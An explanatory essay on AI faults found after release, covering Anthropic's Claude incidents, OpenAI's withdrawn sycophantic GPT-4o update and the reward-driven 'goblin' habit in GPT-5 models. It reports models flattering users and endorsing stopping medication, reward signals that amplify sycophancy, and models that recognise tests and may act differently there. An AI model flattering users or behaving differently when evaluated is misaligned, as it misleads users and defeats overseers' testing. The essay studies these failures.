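# AI errors found only after release, and what they show about the evaluation that missed them

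## What an error found after release says about the tests before it

On 25 August 2025, Anthropic deployed a faulty setting to some of the servers that run its chatbot Claude, and a few people who asked questions in English got answers with Thai or Chinese characters in the middle. The company withdrew the change on 2 September and later added a test for unexpected characters to its release process, according to *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025).

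This was an escaped fault, meaning one that was present at release, passed the pre-release evaluation and came to light in use. Pre-release evaluation means every check that anyone makes before an AI system, or a document written with one, reaches the people who rely on it. It includes a company's test suite and any time a lawyer spends checking a brief that a chatbot helped write. Release can mean deploying a new model, changing a server setting or filing a document with a court. At worst, an escaped fault means that people looked at bad AI output and could not tell it was bad, but the explanation is often more mundane.

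Software testers call a similar kind of error an "escaped defect". The *Glossary of Software Testing Terms* from ASTQB, an American certification body for testers, limits the term to defects missed by a level of testing that was supposed to find defects of that type. A wider sense that also includes defects no test was supposed to find suits AI better, because many AI faults are of this kind. Testers also distinguish a defect, which is a flaw in the system, from a failure, which is what goes wrong when the flaw takes effect. A flawed chatbot can answer correctly thousands of times between failures, which is part of why tests miss its flaws.

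### Lagging and leading indicators

Two useful terms come from the chemical industry, which has its own long history of finding weaknesses too late. A leading indicator is a measure that changes before a failure happens, while a lagging indicator changes only afterward. A monthly test that finds a dead battery in a smoke alarm is a leading indicator, and a fire that reveals the dead battery is a lagging one. HSE's *Developing process safety indicators* (2006), guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, describes learning of a weakness from a major incident as "too late and too costly".

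Leading and lagging indicators can be hard to tell apart. *Thinking about process safety indicators* (Hopkins, 2009) separates three things that a plant can count: alarm tests done on schedule, alarms that fail when tested, and alarms that fail in use. Under HSE's formal definition, an alarm that fails its test is a leading indicator, but one of the regulator's own examples classes it as lagging. Hopkins concluded that the labels matter little. Most of the confusion goes away once one says which failure is meant. A dead battery found in a smoke alarm is a lagging indicator of battery failure but a leading indicator of harm from a fire. Similarly, a fault found after release is a lagging indicator for the pre-release evaluation and can still be an early warning of something worse. A stray Thai greeting does little damage, but it exposed a gap in the evaluation that could have let a more harmful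 fault through.

In Hopkins's three-way split, the number of tests done on schedule measures activity, and managers can raise it by testing less carefully. A long list of evaluations run before a launch likewise shows that people tested, but not that their tests would have caught anything. Hopkins argues that failures in use are better evidence, as long as there are enough of them to calculate a meaningful rate.

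### Training a chatbot and checking it

Some faults in AI systems come from ordinary software, like the server setting above, and others come from training. A chatbot starts as a model that has learned to continue text. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, trains the model further. The company first trains it on good answers written by people or by existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers to a prompt, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The scores are called reward signals. There are usually several, such as whether the answer is correct, helpful, safe and liked by users, and the developer decides how much each one counts.

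Some invented numbers show why the weights matter. Suppose a blunt, correct answer scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.5 for how much users like it, while a flattering, sloppier answer scores 0.7 and 0.95. If accuracy carries nine tenths of the weight, the blunt answer scores higher overall, at 0.86 to 0.725. If the two signals count equally, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.825 to 0.70, and training pushes the model towards flattery. The training scores would not show the problem, because the total would still rise as the developer intended.

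In spring 2025 OpenAI checked each finished candidate model in several ways. Staff compared its scores with those of other versions on fixed sets of questions about mathematics, coding, chat behaviour and other areas. Experts inside the company also talked to the model and judged whether it behaved as it should, which the company informally called "vibe checks". Separate safety tests could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with malicious users, and the tests for invented facts and deception served more to track progress than to stop a release. In A/B tests, the company gave the new version to a small number of users while others kept the old one, then compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. Later that year Anthropic described a similar routine of benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and releases to a small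 "canary" group before everyone else.

These checks miss different errors. A fixed test set contains only the questions somebody thought to ask. Experts can notice problems nobody anticipated, but they read few conversations and report impressions, which are easy to discount when a score disagrees. An A/B test involves real users but measures only what they do. If training already rewarded thumbs-up, a fault that earns thumbs-up will pass the A/B test too.

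### The timeline of an escaped fault

Every case has the same six steps, though some of them may fall on the same day.

| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| Introduced | Someone writes the faulty setting, or training gives the model the bad habit |
| Released | The faulty version reaches people who rely on it |
| First noticed | Someone, often a user, sees that something is off |
| Recognised | Someone able to act accepts that there is a fault |
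| Cause found | Someone works out where the fault comes from |
| Corrected | Someone repairs or withdraws the faulty version |

Detection lag is the time from release until someone able to act recognises the fault. Diagnosis lag is the time from then until the cause is known.

Users can notice an error weeks before the developer recognises it. Users of Claude began to complain about its answers in early August 2025, but Anthropic could not at first tell the complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and it opened an investigation only late in the month. The detection lag includes those weeks, because the users who had noticed the problem could not fix it. Correction can also take several steps. Anthropic's incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), reported on 12 September that the company had found the root causes and deployed mitigations, and on 17 September that the incident was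 resolved.

Public accounts tend to be more definite about the release and repair dates than about what happened between them. For the Thai and Chinese characters, Anthropic says it identified the problem and withdrew the change on 2 September. The detection lag was therefore eight days or less, but these dates don't establish the diagnosis lag. The two lags are still worth separating because a company can end the harm before it understands the fault. It can roll back to an earlier version knowing only that the new one is worse.

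### Five ways past the checks

A coverage gap means that no test looked for this kind of fault. The foreign characters are a clear example, because Anthropic added a test for them only after users had seen them.

In a sampling gap, the tests could have shown the fault but used too few examples. If a fault occurs independently in a share *p* of answers, the chance that none of *n* test answers contains it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A 500-question test will therefore miss a fault that occurs in one answer in a thousand about 61 per cent of the time. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a more extreme example, in which a test of a million conversations is unlikely to reveal a failure that occurs once in ten million. By the formula, the chance of missing it is about 90 per cent.

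Testing on a limited sample of tasks also makes average scores imprecise. If a model solves 80 per cent of the tasks in a 500-task test, chance alone typically moves its score by nearly two percentage points, so a real drop of one point is hard to distinguish from chance. Anthropic said its reliance on "noisy evaluations" was one reason it was slow to find the faults of August 2025.

A mismatch of conditions means that the system or setting tested differed from the one in use. In March 2026 Anthropic shipped a change to Claude Code, its programming assistant, that made the model lose track of its earlier reasoning. Anthropic says in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that two unrelated experiments, one of which ran only on its internal servers, made the bug hard to reproduce.

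An AI model may be able to tell a test from real use. When OpenAI had GPT-5.2 sort conversations into tests and real traffic, the model labelled traditional test material as a test almost every time, but labelled real conversations as tests only 5.4 per cent of the time. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues warn in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that models which infer they are in a test sometimes behave differently there. Recognising a test doesn't prove that the model changed its behaviour, but it makes a good score harder to trust.

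In a judgement error, an evaluator examines faulty output and judges it to be good. The Claude Code bug also comes close to being one, because Anthropic concedes that it got through several human and automated code reviews. But the reviewers were reading program code rather than the model's answers, and the bug took effect only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour.

A decision error occurs when a developer overrules a warning raised before release. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o even though some of its expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI soon withdrew the update because the model flattered users.

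### What counts as evidence of bad judgement

Only a judgement error is direct evidence that evaluators cannot tell good output from bad. In a coverage gap, nobody looked for the fault. In a sampling gap, evaluators checked too few outputs, and in a mismatch of conditions, they tested under different conditions from those after release. A decision error suggests that evaluators can recognise bad output, since somebody sensed the problem and the people in charge released the system anyway. Anyone who reads English can spot a Thai word in an English sentence, so the fault of 25 August shows a weakness in the tests but is not evidence about the limits of human judgement.

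How a case is classified therefore depends on whether a person or program assigned to judge the output received the faulty output before release. One release can fit more than one category. The Claude Code bug involved both a mismatch of conditions and something close to a judgement error, so counting it under only one would misrepresent it.

A missing test may also show a limit of human understanding, if nobody could have imagined the fault. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, tries to define formally when a failure could have been detected. It calls blindness "structural" if no measure built from the available signals could tell the failing system from a healthy one, and "incidental" if such a measure was possible but nobody had put it in place. It classes most of the failures in three of its six categories as incidental, which fits the more ordinary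 explanation that people could have written the missing tests but didn't.

The main example of structural blindness is less convincing. TRL, a widely used open-source library for training language models, had a bug that left the usual training measures looking healthy while the calculation behind them was wrong. But a contributor found the bug by comparing the code with a published specification, so the blindness was structural only if that comparison doesn't count as an available check. It seems wise to be cautious about claiming that nobody could have known about an error.

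### Why a count of escaped faults is not a failure rate

A list of faults found after release can't show that AI systems fail often or that testing is getting worse. Either claim would need a failure rate, which testers define, according to ASTQB, as the number of failures divided by some unit of use, such as the number of transactions. The list includes only some of the failures and doesn't measure use.

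The choice of unit alone can change how widespread a fault appears. Another of the faults of August 2025 sent some requests to the wrong type of server. It affected 0.8 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first and 16 per cent in the worst hour, and Anthropic estimates that about 30 per cent of the Claude Code users active in that period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Measuring a proper rate takes deliberate work. Williams and colleagues sample conversations, apply the same automatic grader to each reply and report misbehaviour per 100,000 replies, but the accuracy of that figure still depends on the grader.

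Testers use the defect detection percentage to measure how much a round of testing caught. It divides the number of faults the testing found by the total of those faults and all the ones found afterwards. If a company's tests catch 45 faults and users report 5 in the first month, the tests score 90 per cent. If another 40 faults surface over the following year, the score falls to 50 per cent, though the tests haven't changed. The measure therefore overstates how well the tests worked when a release is new. Nobody outside the companies can calculate it for the faults of 2025 and 2026, because the accounts from OpenAI and Anthropic describe faults that were released but give no total for those the checks stopped.

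Hopkins points out that where years can pass without a countable event, a single event does not show that safety is getting worse. Similarly, researchers can study the few well-documented AI errors to learn what caused them, but there are too few to show a trend.

Of the 36 public incidents that Bajaj collected, 53 per cent were "silent", meaning that they were found only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review, typically weeks or months late. The collection is small and includes only incidents that were eventually found. Bajaj suspects that evaluation failures are the most underreported class, because they set off no alarm and users' complaints can seldom be traced directly to them.

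The faults people notice are unlikely to resemble the ones they miss. Any reader can see a foreign word in an English answer, but readers may never complain about a false sentence that reads well. Judgement errors, in which a person takes bad output for good, are probably the most underreported, because that person has no reason to report anything. The number of known judgement errors is therefore a minimum, and a short list of them is weak evidence that people judge AI output well.

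## The GPT-4o update withdrawn for flattery, April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with users or flattered them at the expense of accuracy or their own interests. When one user asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". The example comes from *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

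Other exchanges were more serious. Fortune described a screenshot in which the model cheered on a user who claimed to feel like "god" and a "prophet". VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* mentions a user who pretended to have paranoid delusions and whom the model praised for clarity and self-trust. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collected further reports, including one in which ChatGPT endorsed a decision to stop taking medication. Some of these users were baiting the model, and OpenAI's accounts give no figure for how often it behaved this way in ordinary use.

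### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. Staff watched early usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday 27 April they could see the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday 28 April they started a full rollback to an earlier version. OpenAI says this took around 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults.

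The company therefore detected the problem about three days after the rollout began. Users had been posting examples on social media that same weekend, so evidence was easy to find.

The cause took longer to work out. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback. On 2 May, five days after recognising the fault, the company published a fuller account, which still called its explanation an "early assessment". According to Georgetown Law, Aidan McLaughlin, who designs models at OpenAI, wrote on X that the update had first gone out with a system message that had unintended effects on behaviour. Neither of OpenAI's statements lists that message among the causes. It is unclear how much of the flattery came from training and how much from the system message, which OpenAI could change quickly.

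### How several good changes tipped the model

OpenAI's engineers develop many small changes to training separately, test each one, and then combine them into a single model. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI thinks each "may have played a part in tipping the scales" toward flattery when combined.

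One of the changes turned thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users into an additional reward signal. This was sensible because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says user feedback can sometimes favour agreeable answers and so "likely" amplified the shift. OpenAI hasn't said what the primary signal measures or how much weight each signal had.

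Another toy example with invented numbers shows how changes that look harmless alone could add up to this. Suppose a candid answer scores 1.0 on the primary signal and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.8 and 0.9. If user approval has weight *w* and the primary signal has weight 1 − *w*, the candid answer's total is (1 − *w*) × 1.0 + *w* × 0.4, and the flattering answer's total is (1 − *w*) × 0.8 + *w* × 0.9.

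| Weight on user approval | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 0.15 | 0.91 | 0.815 |
| 0.30 | 0.82 | 0.83 |

The flattering answer scores higher than the candid one once the effective weight of user approval passes two sevenths, or about 0.29. Suppose two changes to the training each raise that weight by 0.15. An engineer who tests either change alone will find that the candid answer still wins comfortably, but with both changes in place it loses. Testing each change separately can't rule out this kind of fault, because it appears only when the changes are combined.

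Even a reward lead of 0.01 can matter if training favours high rewards strongly enough. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse an idealised version of this training in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. In their model, the probability of an answer after training is proportional to its original probability times e^(β*r*), where *r* is the answer's reward and β is how strongly training favours high rewards. With two answers, training therefore multiplies the odds of the flattering one by e^(β × its lead). If the two answers start out equally likely, a lead of 0.01 raises the flattering answer's probability to 52.5 per cent when β is 10, and to 73 per cent when β is 100.

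Their general result covers any number of answers. Let *g* be 1 when an answer agrees with a user's false belief and 0 when it doesn't. Training changes the rate of agreement by Cov(*g*, e^(β*r*)) / E[e^(β*r*)], with the covariance and expectation both taken over the original model's answers. Sycophancy grows exactly when the covariance is positive, which roughly means that agreeing answers tend to get higher rewards.

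Real rewards do sometimes seem to favour agreeing with the user. Shapira and colleagues took questions on which a user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged a model's first reply, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. They scored the answers with public reward models, which are programs that predict which of two answers people would prefer. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. When they sampled several answers and kept the one with the highest score, agreement rose with the number of samples on those questions and fell on the others.

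In a Meta study, *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined people's choices directly and found a weak overall preference for agreement. They graded how agreeable the answers were in three datasets where people had picked the better response. The chosen answer was more agreeable than the rejected one more often than it was less agreeable, but the margin was only 10.6 percentage points in one dataset, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. The margin was often largest where the user was right, so people may have wanted correct answers rather than agreement.

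The margin in favour of agreement varied widely between datasets. On Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote on answers from competing models, it reached 23.4 points when the user had made an invalid moral claim. In the dataset with the smallest overall margin, which samples annotators across five countries, people slightly preferred the less agreeable answer to such claims. Chatbot Arena is probably the closer comparison to ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because both come from users reacting to answers in their own conversations. Neither study had OpenAI's data, so their results make its explanation plausible but don't confirm it.

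OpenAI had seen memory, the feature that lets ChatGPT use details from earlier conversations, worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. A later study by Bhattacharjee and colleagues gives some support to the suspicion about memory. Across 14 models, they found that placing a matching profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. OpenAI doesn't say whether its tests included details from earlier conversations. If they didn't, they could have missed this part of the fault because of a mismatch between test conditions and actual use.

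### What each check returned

OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem before release.

| Check | Result for the April update |
|---|---|
| Fixed sets of test questions | Generally looked good, including those on behaviour |
| Expert testers | Some felt that the behaviour was slightly off; some worried about tone and style |
| A/B test | The small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it |
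| Deployment test for sycophancy | None existed |

The last row is surprising because the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, already prohibited sycophancy. The company was also researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but hadn't made that work part of the release process.

The A/B test involved real users, but it relied on the same user approval that training had begun to reward more heavily. In the toy example, a test that counts only approval scores the flattering answer 0.9 and the candid one 0.4. These scores are the same at every weight in the table, including those at which training still favours the candid answer. A good result from such a test therefore adds almost no evidence that the new reward was a good idea.

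The side-by-side comparisons and usage patterns in the A/B test were also weak safeguards. A user who enjoys flattery might well pick the flattering answer and come back the next day, so all these measures could easily be wrong at the same time.

A later experiment shows how poorly user ratings can track accuracy. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. One was told to put accuracy above agreement, two were told to be mildly or strongly agreeable, and a baseline got no such instructions. Naveed and Fain first challenged each version repeatedly on factual questions, arguing for a wrong or alternative answer. The accuracy-first version ended up right 81.9 per cent of the time, the baseline 59.6 per cent and the most agreeable version 8.7 per cent.

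They then had 200 people discuss topics such as the four-day working week, each with one of the four versions. People rated the accuracy-first version significantly lower for respect and satisfaction than any of the others. Its average satisfaction score was 3.76 on a five-point scale, against 4.41 for the baseline. A company choosing between these versions by user ratings would have rejected the most reliable one.

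The ratings came from discussions of opinion and the accuracy scores from separate factual tests, so the results don't show that people knowingly preferred wrong answers. The instructions may have changed the model's warmth as well as its willingness to disagree, so users may have disliked its manner.

The two sycophantic versions got no better ratings than the baseline, whereas OpenAI's test users seemed to like the more flattering update. With about 50 people per version, the experiment could have missed a small difference. OpenAI's users may also have liked the update for another reason, since it contained changes besides the new feedback signal.

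### The version called HH

OpenAI says it gave good test results more weight than a vague warning. Hill and Valentino-DeVries's account reflects worse on the company. According to them, engineers made many candidates for the update and narrowed them down to the handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. One of these, which staff called HH, did best in the A/B test. Four employees said that users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI lists "usage patterns" among its test measures but doesn't say that return visits helped get this update chosen.

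HH then went to Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. A member of the team said it felt off because it did too much to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy problem.

This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing. The team may have discussed the problem without recording it as a formal test result, or some employees may have remembered their concerns as clearer than they were, since they spoke to reporters months after the fault became widely known. The newspaper's account doesn't establish whether either explanation is right, and many of the people it interviewed were anonymous.

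The Decoder, summarizing the investigation, makes the warning stronger still by writing that the team "warned against the release". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team thought HH felt off and that performance metrics outweighed that concern in the final decision, but they don't say that anyone asked to stop the launch.

The investigation is also more definite about the cause. It reports that, after the rollback, staff examined what had gone into HH and found that training had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked. This agrees with OpenAI's explanation, which was qualified with "may have".

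### Missing test, bad decision or bad judgement

The simplest explanation is that OpenAI's tests didn't cover sycophancy. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety research at OpenAI, partly takes this view. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, he writes that OpenAI "hadn't run the right tests" and so didn't know that the model was breaking the company's own rules. OpenAI could easily have run such a test. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, and Georgetown Law lists two sets of test questions that anyone can download.

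Georgetown Law also points to a press report that OpenAI had sharply cut the time and resources for safety testing that April. The reported cut may reflect the company's priorities, but more time would have helped only if someone had used it to run the missing test.

Adler asks what a sycophancy test would have shown. The answer could depend heavily on which test OpenAI picked. In one benchmark that Naveed and Fain ran, the mildly and strongly sycophantic versions both validated users in almost exactly 94.3 per cent of answers. In another test, the model heard each side of the same quarrel in turn. The strongly sycophantic version told both parties they were in the right in 62.7 per cent of cases, and the milder one did so in 40.7 per cent. A team that ran only the first test would have seen almost no difference. The baseline matters too, because a new version may look acceptable beside an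 old one that already flatters people.

Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about AI, thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was its decision to trust its automated evaluations and A/B tests over the experts. OpenAI agrees that launching was "the wrong call".

How bad the decision was depends on how specific the warning was. Testers who look for oddities all day may often say that a new model feels slightly off, and OpenAI hasn't said how many such models turned out fine. If the managers heard only that, trusting the numbers was an understandable mistake. If the Model Behavior team had already identified the sycophancy, the managers overruled people who had found the exact fault. In either case, OpenAI released the update after somebody had noticed that something was wrong.

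The test users may have mistaken flattery for quality, but their approval is weaker evidence of this than it looks. They were using a chatbot and sometimes pressing a button, and nobody had asked them to check the answers for candour. Their overall approval also doesn't show that they liked the flattery in particular.

This fault may also be hard to recognise in a single conversation. A person who hears that their business plan is brilliant can't tell that the same chatbot has said so to everybody else. The pattern becomes obvious when thousands of people post screenshots, which might help explain why the public reaction was so different from the A/B test. People can also tire within days of praise they enjoyed at first, and OpenAI's own explanation is that it had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time.

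The failure seems to have been a wrong decision on top of a gap in what the evaluation covered. The experts who talked to the model at length did sense the problem, so the case is weak evidence that people can't recognise flattery and much stronger evidence that adding up quick reactions to individual answers is a bad way to look for it.

### What OpenAI restored

Going by the dates alone, the correction was fast. OpenAI finished the rollback about five days after the rollout began, and described the restored version as having "more balanced behavior".

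Hill and Valentino-DeVries say that the restored version, known internally as GG and released in late March, was sycophantic too. Their main evidence is a post in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic and annoying. They report that OpenAI did not want to go back further because GG was better than earlier versions at mathematics, science and coding.

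Both descriptions of GG could be true, since a model can be more balanced than HH and still flatter people too much. OpenAI has not published measurements comparing the two versions, so outsiders can't tell how much the rollback reduced the flattery. But if GG had a milder form of the same fault, that fault took about a month to detect. There were early signs in March, when Altman and other leaders received emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, and Altman asked colleagues to look into it.

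The correction would then have taken until August, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model. GPT-5 was less validating and challenged delusional thinking, and many users disliked it. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit study of chatbots, reports that they complained it had forgotten their rapport. OpenAI responded by bringing GPT-4o back for paying customers. In October Altman promised a version with a personality closer to what people had liked about GPT-4o.

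That same month Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. User approval was now a business target as well as a training signal and a test result, and a less flattering model put that target at risk.

### What changed afterwards

In May 2025, OpenAI promised to treat faults in a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process, give hands-on testing more weight, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It had said little about the April update because it expected the effects to be small, but it would now announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations.

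Outsiders have had trouble checking most of this. Georgetown Law found that by the end of July 2025, OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them. The promise to let users choose between several ChatGPT personalities is easy to confirm, because they could do so by that autumn. That gives users more control, but they can still choose a flattering one. The promise to block bad launches is harder to check, since the public rarely hears about models that a company decides not to release.

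In independent tests, psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the non-profit Common Sense Media, found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, although it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. A laboratory at MIT also found improvement in its handling of simulated mental health crises.

Sycophancy has not gone away. On questions where the user stated a view, Naveed and Fain found that GPT-5.4-mini with no special instructions sided with the user between 71.7 and 79.9 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would be neutral. This suggests that ordinary training still produces a model that tends to side with the user. It does not show that OpenAI broke its promises, because they tested a small model outside ChatGPT and agreeing with someone isn't always a fault.

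The most serious claims about GPT-4o concern deaths. By November 2025 OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits, including one filed in August by the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager. He had begun talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March and took his own life in April. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family. After the parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations, but the claim that its product caused a death remains an allegation unless a court upholds it. The update of 24 April can't explain how his conversations about suicide started, because they began the month before.

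The newspaper also found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, nine of whom went to hospital and three of whom died. These cases can't show how many of the crises would have happened anyway. After releasing GPT-5, OpenAI estimated that 0.07 per cent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which is about 560,000 people given 800 million weekly users. This estimate also doesn't separate people the chatbot made worse from people who were already ill.

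Experiments offer better evidence of cause, though for much milder harms. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did, even when the user described deception or illegal acts. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict with another person. The April update was live for only a few days, but 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so even a small effect of this kind could have reached many of them.

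## The creature words in the GPT-5 models: a training fault passed to the next model

OpenAI ended the worst of GPT-4o's flattery within days by going back one version. Its GPT-5 models had a sillier fault that lasted through several releases. They kept putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors, and the habit turned up again in a model that OpenAI was already training when it found the cause. *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (Mother Jones, 2026) quotes users who had received phrases such as "because ovens are filthy little goblins" and "brutal little goblin of a dynamic".

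Most of what the public knows comes from OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, published on 29 April 2026. It gives percentage increases and shares, but not the number of answers that contained a goblin.

### The first count

OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, and users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, so the company checked the model's answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked colleagues to include those words in the check. They found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. OpenAI says the habit may have started before GPT-5.1.

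OpenAI says the frequency of the words didn't look especially alarming at the time, and it describes no further work on them until GPT-5.4. That choice was defensible, because a rare word can nearly triple in frequency and still be rare, and a single "little goblin" does no harm. Anyone who read one such answer would have been right to pass it, since the fault was in how often the words appeared.

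The usual tests were unlikely to catch the models' increased use of words like "goblin". OpenAI contrasts this fault with bugs that lower a test score or cause a spike in a training measure. No test counted creature words, which was a gap in coverage, and a small test might have missed the increase anyway because the words were so rare. OpenAI could see the increase because it counted words in real traffic.

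### From a personality to a reward

The words became much more common with GPT-5.4, which came out by March 2026. Some users complained of seeing "goblin" in "almost every conversation", according to Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us*. OpenAI looked again and found that the mentions clustered in "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Its system prompt told the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5 per cent of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7 per cent of all mentions of "goblin". On average, a Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many mentions of "goblin" as any other response.

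PC Gamer's *Where the goblins came from* reports figures from an OpenAI chart comparing GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.2. Mentions rose by 3,881 per cent under the Nerdy personality, 737 per cent under Quirky and 265 per cent under Friendly, and fell under Efficient and Professional. OpenAI took this uneven pattern as evidence against a general internet trend as the cause, because it would have expected a trend to spread more evenly.

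A prompt that asks for playful language will produce some mentions of goblins by itself, but the words had become more common from release to release, so OpenAI suspected its training. It used Codex, its programming assistant, to compare answers the model had produced during reinforcement learning. Answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" were compared with answers to the same task that contained neither word. Keeping the task the same matters because questions about fantasy games draw more mentions of goblins than questions about tax, and answers to the two kinds of question may score differently for unrelated reasons.

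The reward signal that stood out was one OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality. It tended to give answers with creature words higher scores in 76.2 per cent of the datasets in the audit. This is a share of datasets, so it doesn't show how often individual answers with those words scored higher, or by how much.

Unlike the GPT-4o update, which rewarded what users approved of, this signal rewarded playfulness, a style OpenAI had chosen. Metaphors with creatures happened to score well on it.

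### How the habit spread beyond Nerdy

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, which left a third of the goblin mentions unexplained. To test whether the habit was spreading, the company tracked the creature words during training with and without the prompt. As mentions rose with the prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion without it. For example, if the rate with the prompt rose from 100 to 400 per 100,000 answers, the rate without it might rise from 1 to 4, so the habit could still look specific to the Nerdy personality even as it spread to all answers.

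OpenAI concludes that the evidence "suggests" transfer from the Nerdy training. Something else in the same training could also have raised both rates. A run without the Nerdy reward would have helped to distinguish these explanations, but OpenAI doesn't report one. The chart is also hard to reconcile with equal relative growth, since mentions rose far less under Friendly than under Nerdy. This may be because answers to real users differ from the samples OpenAI took during training, but OpenAI doesn't discuss the discrepancy.

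Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, studied this kind of spread in small open models. They trained 120 versions, covering two base models, four habits (including saying "goblin") and 15 system prompts, and checked whether a habit learned under one prompt appeared under others. Habits learned under "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely. Before training, they measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal activity from its default state. The further a prompt moved it, the more a habit learned under that prompt tended to stay confined to it. The average correlation was 0.72 in one base model and 0.59 in the other.

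On this evidence, a habit learned under a distinctive persona like Nerdy should stay fairly contained to that persona. After training with a "playful" prompt, the goblin rate was 61.9 percentage points higher under that prompt than under the others. But earlier training could make the habit spread more. When Zhao and colleagues first trained the model to answer under the playful prompt much as it did by default, the later gap fell from 61.9 to 51.3 points for goblins and from 26.0 to 5.6 for sycophancy. Commercial models go through many stages of training, so something similar may have happened at OpenAI. The comparison is loose, because these small models learned by imitating answers that always contained "Goblin", while OpenAI's training rewarded such words without requiring them.

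### Reused answers

Spread within one training run doesn't explain how the words could reach a later model. OpenAI's explanation is that developers reuse what models write. Reinforcement learning produces a great many answers, and some of them can later serve as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate the answers it is given. OpenAI describes a loop:

1. The reward favours a playful style.
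2. Some of the rewarded answers contain creature words.
3. Training makes those words more common in the model's answers.
4. Developers use some of these answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
5. The model trained on the examples produces the words more readily.

The loop can make the fault grow with each round of training. Suppose the reward triples the frequency of "goblin" in each round, starting from the level the last round reached. If the word first appears in 1 answer out of 10,000, it will appear in 3 after one round, 9 after two and 27 after three. Removing the reward then stops the growth, but the old examples can still train the next model to use "goblin" in 27 answers out of 10,000. A repair therefore has to deal with both the reward and the examples. OpenAI says it removed the reward signal and filtered training data that contained creature words.

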